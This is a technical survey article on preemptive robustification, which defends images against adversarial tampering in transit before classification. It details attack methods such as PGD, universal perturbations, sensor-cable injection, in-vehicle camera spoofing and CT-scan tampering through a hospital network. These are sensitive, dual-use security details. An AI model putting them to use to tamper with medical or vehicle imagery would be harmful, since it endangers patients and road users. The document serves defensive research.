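# Preemptive robustification: protecting sensor data from man-in-the-middle attacks before it reaches a classifier

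## The sensor, the classifier and the order in which attacker and defender act

Preemptive robustification is a method of protecting an image, a recording or other sensor data against later tampering. Before the data goes to a machine-learning classifier, whoever holds it makes a very small change, computed to make the classifier's answer hard to overturn. If someone then alters the data on the way to cause a wrong answer, the earlier change should make that attempt fail. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, a branch of machine-learning security that took shape in the early 2010s.

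A sender owns a sensor, such as a phone camera, and the data it produces. The sender transmits the data to the target classifier, a program that assigns it a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". A man-in-the-middle attacker can read and change the data in transit. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) gives the example of someone uploading a photograph to social media. An attacker intercepts and alters the photograph, and the site's automatic tagging then mislabels it, possibly in a way that insults the person who posted it.

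### Adversarial perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't change the answer, because its changes to individual input values aren't coordinated. This difference can be demonstrated with a toy classifier.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), each between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "dog" if the total is above zero and "cat" if it is below. A photograph of a dog scores 0.5. An attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 0.031 and raises every other number by the same amount. Each change reduces the total by only 0.00031, but together the 3,072 changes reduce it by about 0.95, to −0.45, and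 the answer becomes "cat". A real neural network is not a single weighted sum, but for small changes to the image it behaves enough like one for the same attack to work.

The value 0.031 is 8/255, the most common budget in this literature. Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. A change of eight levels is about 3% of the full range and is hard to notice on most photographs.

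A budget is set in a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. On the 3,072-number image, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value, or about 127 levels to only one value. Moving every value by eight levels has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so that change is within the ℓ∞ budget but far outside the ℓ2 budget. Preemptive robustification has both an attack budget, ε_A, and a defence budget, ε_D, which limits how far the sender may change the data to protect it.

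Most experiments use one of two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of the small size just described. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and researchers usually feed its images to the classifier at 224 by 224 pixels. The usual ℓ∞ attack budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

### Attacking, training and proving

The standard way to find an adversarial perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. The gradient of the loss shows, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it makes matters worse. PGD starts from the image x, often with a little random noise added, and repeats one step:

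x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the correct label, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the result back within the budget around x and into the valid range of pixel values. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 for training on CIFAR-10, so four steps in the same direction are enough to reach the edge of the budget.

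Researchers score classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, because a badly tuned PGD can make a weak classifier look strong. Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size (APGD). Another, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class, and Square uses only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Square is included to test classifiers whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though small changes to the image can still cause errors. It adds little when the gradients are informative. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square caused no errors on its models that the APGD attacks had missed.

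All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients on the target classifier. An attacker who cannot may compute the perturbation on a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and send the result to the target. These transfer attacks often succeed because separately trained networks share weaknesses. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) build their whole defence around transfer attacks because they argue that real attackers typically lack the target model's parameters.

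Adversarial training is the best-established defence. The trainer runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and teaches the classifier to label the attacked version correctly. In symbols, the trainer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the sum, over all training images, of the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of Σ max L(f_θ(x′), y), where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε_A

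The result is an empirical defence. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is only an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it. For example, on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, a 2024 model with an added component called MeanSparse scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that component.

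A certified method proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's answer for a given image. It does this either by bounding the network's outputs over the whole permitted region or by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the image (randomised smoothing). The certified error is the share of images for which the method cannot prove a correct answer. Certification has reduced accuracy. For example, a 2020 model on RobustBench has a certified error of 67.76% on CIFAR-10 and classifies only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly. Certified defences have improved since then, but Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that they still often slow the classifier down considerably or do worse than adversarially trained models under attack.

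### How good robust classifiers are now

The 2018 model that made adversarial training standard classifies 44.04% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. The top model on RobustBench now reaches 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard has no model newer than 2024, so later results have to come from other sources. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with 50 million synthetic images.

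*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, after scaling up both the model and the synthetic data. Results at exactly 4/255 are lower, including those for a Swin-L network that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked on a sample of 1,000 images. In the table, clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images classified correctly.

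| Data and ℓ∞ attack budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-B/2 | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
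| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-B | 76.30% | 56.42% | Huang and colleagues |

The zero in the top row is the reason the field exists. An ordinary classifier with nearly 95% accuracy has none left under attack.

The best robust classifier fails on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, but not all of these errors are recoverable. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had spoiled the image itself. Assuming people would get all the other images right, they put human accuracy on the attacked set at 90.46%. The model is therefore about 17 points below human accuracy, compared with 26 points below perfect accuracy.

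Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with normally trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. (The 95.13% in the table beats the undefended network above it only because that network is old; the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10.) Robust accuracy also covers little besides small changes to natural photographs. When Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, the four classifiers they tested matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of other people matched those choices in at least 85% of cases.

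### From capture to classification

In the man-in-the-middle setting, events come in a fixed order once the classifier is trained and running:

1. **Capture.** The sensor records the data, which sits on the sender's own device.
2. **Protection.** The sender computes a defensive perturbation d, no larger than ε_D, and adds it.
3. **Transmission.** The protected data x + d leaves the device for a network, a server or a storage account.
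4. **Attack.** The attacker reads x + d and adds an adversarial perturbation a, no larger than ε_A.
5. **Classification.** The target classifier receives x + d + a and gives an answer.

Adversarial training comes before all five. It protects every input the classifier receives and adds no computation to each prediction. However, only the classifier's owner can do it, not a person posting photographs, and the owner must replace the deployed model to do so.

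Other defences act after the attack but before the classifier gives its answer. Some purify the input, for instance by adding noise and then using a generative model to remove it along with the attacker's changes. Others try to detect attacked inputs and reject them. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) write that these methods can be added to an existing classifier without retraining, but that they require extra computation on every input and lose some accuracy on clean ones. They also have a poor record against determined attackers. RobustBench excludes defences that depend on randomness or an optimisation loop during classification because, as Huang and colleagues note, attacks designed for those defences have often broken them.

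Preemptive robustification happens at step 2. The classifier's owner does not have to do anything or even know about it, and the sender does the extra work once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects only data that someone has processed and does not work for a classifier with no robustness of its own. It can be combined with the other defences because each acts at a different time.

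The toy classifier shows what the sender gains by acting at step 2. The dog photograph scored 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could lower that by 0.96. If the sender has the same budget and first moves every value in the opposite direction, the score rises to 1.46. The attacker then brings it back down to 0.5, and the answer is still "dog". The two changes cancel exactly because the classifier is linear and the budgets are equal. Real classifiers are nonlinear, so the sender's best direction from the original point may not be opposite to the direction the attacker takes from the new one, and the sender has to search for a good d.

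### Why the sender can go first

Preemptive robustification would not help if the attacker had access to the data at capture. In the usual research setting, the attacker starts from the clean image and the defender can change only the classifier. Moon and colleagues base their defence on the observation that a person uploading a photograph controls it before anyone else does. They add that the sender discards the original after protecting it, so the attacker sees only the changed version. An attacker with a copy of the original could attack that and send it on instead, bypassing the protection.

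So the sender needs to finish protecting the data somewhere the attacker cannot reach. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the camera, or on the software that handles an image before export, because an attacker with full control there defeats any defence on the sender's side. Liang and Pun are less specific, placing protection at the stage of storage and transmission. That is safe only if the attacker cannot reach the storage at the time, because protection applied after the attacker's first access is not preemptive.

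The defender acts first and the attacker last, so it matters a good deal whether the attacker knows about the defence. An unaware attacker takes x + d for an ordinary image and attacks it as usual. An aware attacker knows that the sender has protected the image and may try to undo d or work out what the original image was. The papers define "white-box" differently. Moon and colleagues use it for an aware attacker, while Wang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the target classifier's gradients but does not know about the defence.

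### The difference from privacy cloaks

The privacy tools Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) slightly alter photographs of people before upload so that face-recognition systems fail to identify them. Preemptive robustification also alters the image at this stage and must also keep the change hard to see, but its purpose is to help the classifier label the image correctly despite a later attack.

A user who cloaks a picture is working against whoever runs the classifier, and the cloak is itself an adversarial perturbation meant to cause misidentification. In preemptive robustification, the sender wants the classifier to be right and the opponent is a third party between them, so the sender perturbs the picture to make its correct label harder to change. Moon and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and the earlier privacy tools. An author who uses the word "preemptive" may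 have either purpose in mind. Wang and colleagues, for example, list deepfake prevention, which normally aims to spoil a model's output, among the uses of preemptive defences.

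## How an attacker gets between a camera and a classifier

The sender has to protect an image before an attacker can reach it, so it matters where attackers can get in. A picture starts as electrical signals in an image sensor and travels along a short cable to a processor, which turns it into an ordinary image. It may then go over a USB or network cable to another computer, or over the internet to a company's server. Researchers have tampered with images at several of these points, mostly in the laboratory, but none of them reports a case of malicious tampering.

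### Between the sensor and the processor

The cable from the sensor to the processor usually follows the MIPI CSI-2 standard. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that standard implementations neither encrypt the pixel data nor check where it came from. Someone who opens the device can connect other hardware in the sensor's place, and the processor will accept a fabricated video as its own camera's output. An attacker can also alter the real camera's images. *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes another group's work in which a programmable chip on this link added strips to the images to fool a classifier, though the chip could only produce monochrome strips.

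An attacker can also disturb the cable with radio waves. In a laboratory test for *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), a 3-watt signal from an antenna five centimetres from the cable visibly altered the captured images. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an attack on a modern imaging device with closed hardware. The attack used a single unoptimised frequency and no inside knowledge of the recognition model.

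This kind of attacker can write to the link but not read from it, so they are not a man in the middle in the full sense. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) assumes an attacker who can get close to the camera, without needing a line of sight, but never sees its output. Such an attacker cannot synchronise the signal with the camera's sensor readout, which limits how accurately they can draw a chosen image. They also cannot compute a perturbation for the picture the camera is taking, since they do not know what is in it.

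These attacks may be detectable with little overhead. Image sensors have some pixels that are covered by a light-blocking shield but otherwise identical to the rest, so an unexpected signal in them did not come from the scene. *Lightweight Detection* studies how radio attacks affect these pixels, but most commercial sensors do not let users read them.

Preemptive robustification would not help much here. The software that protects the image would normally run on the processor, at the far end of the cable, after the attacker had already changed the image. Protection would come before the attack only if the sensor itself applied it.

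### A device on a USB camera's cable

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström placed a small computer between a USB camera and the machine running an object detector. An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. Their device reads every frame, adds a perturbation and passes the frame on, and it appears to the machine as an ordinary camera. The attacker needs access to the cable but not to the machine's operating system, which is usually much better protected. The attacker also needs the detector's parameters to compute the perturbation from its gradients. Wu and colleagues add that a dishonest manufacturer could build the perturbation into the camera.

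An attacker has little time to alter each frame of a live stream. PGD needs several passes through the detector for each image, and a new frame arrives every tenth of a second or faster. On a desktop graphics card, the version of the attack that computes a new perturbation for each image processed 12.44 frames per second, just above the 10 frames per second of the driving video the group used. A device small enough to hide on a cable would be far slower.

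A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance, that misleads the model when added to almost any image. During the attack, the device on the cable only has to add this pattern to every frame. The attacker does not need to have seen the frames beforehand.

Wu and colleagues compute the pattern δ by going through a set of sample images many times. They start from zero and repeat one step for each image x:

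δ ← Π[ δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)) ]

This is PGD with one perturbation shared by every image in the set, and Π again keeps the result within the attack budget. After each pass through the set, the method multiplies the step size α by a number slightly below 1 (0.98 in the main test), so that later steps refine the pattern instead of undoing one another. The loss L grows with the confidence and class scores of all the detector's candidate boxes. Raising L makes the detector report objects that aren't there, and lowering it makes the detector miss real ones.

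The main test used video from CARLA, a driving simulator. The group computed a pattern from one simulated map and tried it on 30-second clips from that map and six others, with different roads, weather and times of day. The attack budget was 8, presumably eight colour levels out of 255. The detector reported an average of 346 boxes per frame on the original map and averages of 25 to 100 on the other six. On six of the seven maps, fewer than 2% of the boxes matched those reported without the attack, and on the remaining map 11% did. An existing attack called TOG, which also used a universal pattern in this test, produced about three boxes per frame or fewer on every map.

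The group reports these numbers because it objects to the usual measure, mean average precision (mAP), which scores a detector by how well its boxes and labels match the true ones. An attack that fills the image with false boxes and an attack that deletes every box can both bring mAP down to zero, although they would have very different effects on a car. The measure also ignores how confident the detector is in a false object once the score has reached zero. And it mixes the damage done by the attack with mistakes the detector was already making:

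(attacked output − truth) = (attacked output − normal output) + (normal output − truth)

The attacker causes only the first bracketed term on the right. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the change in confidence, the number of boxes and the share of boxes that stay the same.

The objection seems right for object detectors. It matters less for a classifier that gives one label per image, because each answer is either right or wrong, although robust accuracy still includes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The replacement measures have their own bias, since counting boxes favours an attack designed to produce them. The simulator results also cover only false objects. A pattern that made pedestrians disappear would be more dangerous than hundreds of extra boxes, and harder for an engineer to spot.

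All the measurements come from stored photographs and simulated video, not from a vehicle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the work among digital attacks on object detectors that assume full access to the model. The hardware does show that someone with access to the cable can apply such an attack to a working camera.

To protect video against this device, the defence would have to run inside the camera. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) propose putting a small neural network in the camera's firmware to protect each image before it leaves the camera.

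### Cameras on a vehicle's Ethernet network

Some cameras send their video over Ethernet, which lets an attacker reach it without touching the camera or its cable. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, studied GigE Vision, a common standard for such cameras. Their attacker wants to make a car stop safely, for example to rob it. The attacker first takes over another component on the car's Ethernet network and from there gets between the camera and the driver-assistance computer. Peri and Wool assumed the takeover was possible, citing earlier work on breaking into such components.

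They tested the rest on a Kia Niro fitted with a front-facing camera and a computer running experimental driver-assistance software. Their tool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal strip of it or a small patch, and they used it to insert stop signs and red lights. An object detector reliably recognised the stop sign when the tool replaced 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows, and 65 rows were enough for the red light.

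The test used a real camera, network and road video, but the car did not brake in response to a fake sign. Peri and Wool inferred its reaction by running a standard object detector on the altered frames.

Peri and Wool inserted complete signs rather than small perturbations. Preemptive robustification does not protect against this, because the inserted pixels replace the protected ones and the change is far larger than any normal attack budget.

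Peri and Wool also assume that the attacker has limited time. It can copy the previous frame, alter part of it using prepared material and get the result to the computer before the genuine data, but it cannot intercept, modify and forward the current frame quickly enough. That would rule out a perturbation computed for the current frame. A universal perturbation might still work, since the attacker could prepare it in advance, but Peri and Wool did not try one.

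They also looked for defences that need no cryptography and no new camera. Software that monitored the picture for sudden changes caught replaced frames well, but on a large public set of driving videos it did no better than guessing when the attacker inserted only a patch. Having the camera randomly change the width of each frame by a few pixels worked better. Because the video travels row by row, a patch prepared for the wrong width comes out slanted and in the wrong colours, and the detector usually fails to recognise it.

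If the width can take 2^b values, the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2^b for each frame. One correct guess is not enough, because the computer must detect the sign for at least 2.58 seconds before it stops the car, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. In the tests, the best attack kept a stop sign visible for 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success. This protection depends on the attacker not seeing the width commands sent to the camera, but a real man-in-the-middle attacker might see them, since they travel over the same network.

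### CT scans in a hospital network

The most realistic interception took place in a working hospital, where Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, had permission to test the radiology department. They entered at night after cleaning staff had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries scans to the hospital's archive. They could then control the computer wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

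The researchers then scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and manipulate its images. The hospital's system sent the scan over the network twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but left the contents readable. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. Older scanners and databases often could not support it. An attacker did not always need physical access, since a quick search found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet. These findings date from 2019, and some hospitals may have improved their networks since.

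To alter a scan, the researchers' program cuts out a small cube, blanks the middle and has a neural network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then puts the cube back. The network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network, itself trained to tell real images from generated ones, will classify as real. The researchers trained one GAN to add signs of lung cancer and another to remove them.

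Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered any. The researchers also ran a screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. In the table, each radiologist's reading of each scan counts separately.

| Type of scan | Radiologists | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | Found cancer in 89 of 90 readings | Found cancer in 30 of 30 |
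| Cancer removed (30 scans) | Found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings | Found no cancer in 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered, with cancer (10 scans) | Found cancer in 29 of 30 readings | Found cancer in 10 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer (10 scans) | Found no cancer in 30 of 30 readings | Found no cancer in 10 of 10 |

Mirsky and colleagues write that the tampering completely fooled the screening model, but in their results the model still found cancer in four of the scans where they had tried to remove it. The radiologists read unaltered scans almost perfectly, so the tampering clearly caused the errors.

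Warning the radiologists helped only a little. After the researchers explained the attack and asked them to find the altered nodules in another 20 scans, added cancers still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time, and removed ones 87% or 90% of the time (the paper's introduction and results section give different figures). The quality of the GAN mattered. When the researchers instead pasted nodules from other patients into ten scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fake.

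The team intercepted a dummy's scan in the hospital, but the radiologists read different scans, which the team had taken from a public research collection and altered elsewhere. An attacker could very likely combine the interception and the alteration, because the program runs automatically in milliseconds.

Like the inserted stop signs, CT-GAN changes what the image shows, so it fools people as well as software. A defensive perturbation is not meant to prevent that. But an attacker with the same network access could instead add a small adversarial perturbation that targets only the screening software and is invisible to the radiologist. Protecting each scan on the scanner's workstation might help against that attacker, because the intercepting device was connected further along the cable.

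### Images on their way to a server

Photographs sent to an online service are harder to intercept than the hospital's scans because the connection is normally encrypted. The best-known paper on attacking them is *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), a different group from Wang, Chang and colleagues, who developed a preemptive defence. They argue that an attacker in the middle cannot repeatedly test images on the target classifier without raising an alarm, or start a new search for each intercepted image. So they train a generative model that makes any image adversarial in a single pass.

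The model is a variational autoencoder. One part, the encoder, condenses an image into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. After normal training, the attacker leaves the encoder alone and retrains the decoder to minimise

c · max( max over i≠t of Z_i − Z_t , −κ ) + ‖g(x) − x‖₂

Here x is the original image, g(x) is the rebuilt one, Z_i is the classifier's score for class i on the rebuilt image, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term falls as t's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ. The second term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

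The attacker can put the whole autoencoder between the camera and the classifier. Some systems, such as certain sensor networks, already compress data with an encoder before sending it, so the attacker only has to replace the decoder. The receiver in these systems never has the original image to compare with the rebuilt one.

The tests used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. When the attacker had the target classifier's gradients, the attack produced each chosen wrong label at least 95% of the time. With a surrogate, its average success rate was 38% on MNIST and about 58% on CIFAR-10.

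The attack is fast, taking about a third of a millisecond for a CIFAR-10 image. The claim that it is 10,000 times faster than older methods is more doubtful, because it relies on a time of nearly two seconds for an older attack that takes only one gradient step. Most of that time was probably software overhead.

The changes are also large, with an average ℓ2 length of about 4.8 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly three times the longest change that fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A defence that holds at the usual budgets may therefore fail against this attack. However, the images come out blurred, which the researchers attribute to the autoencoder's limited ability to reconstruct them, so a person would also be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

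Wang, Li and colleagues discuss how someone might attack a cloud service that labels images. They conclude that changing the data in transit would be difficult because of encryption and well-protected routers. They suggest compromising the sender's own computer instead, for example with a tampered copy of the program that connects to the service. The tampered program would alter each image before encrypting and sending it. Despite the paper's title, they did not intercept any traffic, and they left an attack on a real application to future work.

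The photo-upload scenario of Moon and colleagues has the same difficulty. They do not demonstrate intercepting a photo on a network or explain how the attacker gets past encryption. A real attacker would probably need to control software on the user's phone or have access to the company's systems after the photo is decrypted.

Preemptive robustification could still work against an attacker inside the company, who sees only the protected photograph. Malicious software on the phone is more of a problem. If it handles only the finished file, the protection is already in place. But if it can read the user's photo library, it can take the unprotected original, and with enough control it can switch the protection off. Frosio and Kautz avoid this problem by assuming that the protection runs in an environment the attacker cannot enter, which few ordinary phone apps could guarantee.

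### What the usual citations show

Papers on preemptive robustification tend to present interception as a better-established danger than the works they cite show. Moon and colleagues cite three works: a one-page encyclopaedia entry on man-in-the-middle attacks in general, a work on attacks against real-time video classifiers, and the paper by Wang, Li and colleagues.

Frosio and Kautz write that such attacks can arise in practice when a device sends its data to a remote machine. They cite RobustSense, a 2022 paper on defending systems that use Wi-Fi to recognise human activity. These systems work out what people are doing from how their bodies disturb radio signals, so an attacker would have to alter radio measurements, not photographs.

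Frosio and Kautz cite only Wang, Li and colleagues on the threat to cars, and that group mentions autonomous vehicles as a possible application but tested no vehicle, camera or network. Peri and Wool, as well as Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, are better sources for this threat because both groups changed video on a working camera connection.

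## Searching for a nearby image that resists attack

The sender has to choose a defensive perturbation without knowing which attack will come. Moon and colleagues therefore use a program that attacks the image on the sender's device, changes the image so that the attack does less harm, and repeats both steps many times. The result should look like the original and keep its label under any attack within the budget.

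### A linear example

A smaller version of the earlier toy classifier illustrates the goal of the search. It multiplies three input numbers by the weights w = (2, −1, 1) and adds the results. A positive score still means "dog" and a negative one "cat". The input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it "dog".

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lowers the first and third numbers by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. This lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, to −0.3, and the answer becomes "cat". If the sender has the same budget and makes the opposite change first, the input becomes (0.5, 0, 0.3) and the score rises to 1.3. The attack then lowers the score to 0.5, and the answer is still "dog".

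No attack within this budget can change the score by more than 0.8, so any input that scores above 0.8 is safe. The original was 0.3 short, and the sender could have raised its score above 0.8 by moving each number slightly more than 0.075. If the sender and attacker have equal budgets, the sender can protect any input that the classifier already gets right, however narrowly, as long as the changes stay within the valid range of values.

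A neural network has no fixed safety margin like this 0.8. How much damage an attack can do depends on the image it starts from, and an image that the classifier labels with high confidence may still be close to a wrong class. The sender therefore can't rely on raising the confidence alone and has to check each candidate image by attacking it.

### The robust region

Moon and colleagues call the set of safe images the robust region of the classifier c. An image is in the region if every image within the attack budget of it gets the same label:

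R(c) = { x : c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε_A }

In the linear example, the robust region consists of all inputs that score above 0.8 or below −0.8. It can include misclassified images, such as a photograph of a dog that the classifier firmly labels "cat". An image therefore counts as preemptively robust against an unaware attacker only if the robust region contains an image within ε_D of it that the classifier labels correctly.

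A program cannot search for such an image directly, because "inside the region" and "outside the region" give it no gradient to follow. The usual substitute is the cross-entropy loss L, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. The sender's problem then becomes a min-max problem:

min over x_r of max over x_a of L(x_a, c(x)), where ‖x_r − x‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖x_a − x_r‖ ≤ ε_A

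Here x is the original image, x_r is the protected image, and x_a is x_r after an attack. The sender picks the x_r for which the worst possible attack does the least damage. The label c(x) is the classifier's prediction for the original image, used because the sender's program usually doesn't have the correct label.

The definition has two requirements, the right label and a place in the robust region, but this problem has only one loss. A more literal version would add two losses together:

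h(x_r) = L(x_r, c(x)) + max over x_a of L(x_a, c(x_r))

Lemma 1 in the paper justifies the shorter version. Let W be the worst loss in the min-max problem. If W is at most 0.693 (−log 0.5), then h is at most 2W, so making W small also makes h small. In the proof, the loss of x_r itself is at most W because an attacker could leave x_r unchanged. A loss of 0.693 or less means the classifier gives the label c(x) a probability of at least 50%, so x_r has the same label as x. Both parts of h then refer to the same label, and the first part is at most W while the second equals W.

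If the lemma's condition holds, meaning W is below 0.693, the classifier gives the original label a probability above 50% on every image that the attacker could produce, so x_r is in the robust region.

Moon and colleagues measured the loss for CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier labeled correctly, and 99.3% of the protected versions met the condition. The true worst-case figure must be lower, because in every CIFAR-10 test in the paper, fewer than 97% of such images kept their correct label when an unaware attacker used AutoAttack. The measurement must have used a weaker attack, presumably the PGD attack that the search uses.

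### The bi-level algorithm

The method is a bi-level optimisation, meaning that each step of one search contains a complete run of another. The outer search improves the protected image and the inner one attacks it:

1. Start with x_r equal to the original image, or at a random point within ε_D of it.
2. Add random noise to x_r and run PGD from there, with 20 steps of size ε_A/4 and c(x) as the label.
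3. Compute how the loss of the attacked image would change if x_r moved. If there are several attacks from different random starts, average their gradients.
4. Move x_r a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and project it back to within ε_D of the original.
5. Return to step 2, until x_r has had 100 updates.

Step 3 averages over attacks because the random noise makes each one slightly different, and x_r should resist all of them. In the experiments, though, Moon and colleagues ran only one attack per update. For ℓ∞ budgets, they also replaced the projection in step 4 with a change of variables that keeps the image within the budget, and used a standard optimiser that sets a separate step size for each pixel value.

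In the linear example, one pass is enough to find the right direction, because the inner attack subtracts 0.8 from the score wherever it starts and the gradient always points the same way. In a neural network, the attack's effect and the gradient both change as x_r moves, so the program has to rerun the attack after each update.

Step 3 is difficult because moving x_r also moves the starting point of the attack and may change each of its 20 steps. With an ℓ∞ budget, however, each attack step depends only on the signs of the gradient, and a tiny change to the image normally leaves those signs the same. Moving x_r slightly then moves the attacked image by the same amount, so the program can take the gradient at the attacked image and apply it to x_r.

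An ℓ2 attack moves a distance α along the gradient g, and a tiny change to the image can turn g in a new direction. The derivative of one attack step is

I + α (I − ĝĝᵀ) H / ‖g‖₂

where I is the identity matrix, ĝ is g scaled to length one, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trouble comes from dividing by the length of g. As the protection starts to work, the loss around the image flattens out and g shrinks towards zero, which can make the whole term very large. Moon and colleagues prove that each attack step can multiply the length of the update by at most 1 + αλ/‖g‖₂, where λ is the size of H's largest eigenvalue. If that factor were 2, twenty steps could multiply the update by about a million.

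They therefore drop the term containing H. Without it, the ℓ2 search follows the same simple rule as the ℓ∞ search and needs much less memory. They tested this on a single CIFAR-10 image, where the exact gradient was unstable and failed to protect the image, while the simplified one succeeded. The bound shows that the exact gradient can explode but not how often, so one image is weak evidence. Still, the simplified gradient clearly works well enough in the main results.

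A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the inner attack is worth the extra computation. They adapted an older method that makes images easier to recognise under ordinary damage such as noise. The older method raises the classifier's confidence in the right label but never attacks the image. On a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.0% with no protection, 74.0% with the older method and 82.2% with the bi-level search. Both methods computed their changes on a surrogate, and the older one probably failed partly because it fit the surrogate too closely. Its accuracy rose to 77.1% when Wang and colleagues stopped it after two updates instead of 100.

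### Training a classifier to expect protection

The search works with an existing classifier. Moon and colleagues also propose preemptively robust training, which changes the objective of adversarial training to produce a classifier for which more images can be protected.

Ordinary adversarial training tries to put every training image at a safe distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, but this can be impossible. Suppose training images of a dog and a cat differ by only 0.1 in each coordinate, and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. The attacker could turn either image into the other, so no classifier can be right about both under attack. Moving the boundary away from one image may also cause mistakes on others nearby, which is one possible explanation for why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

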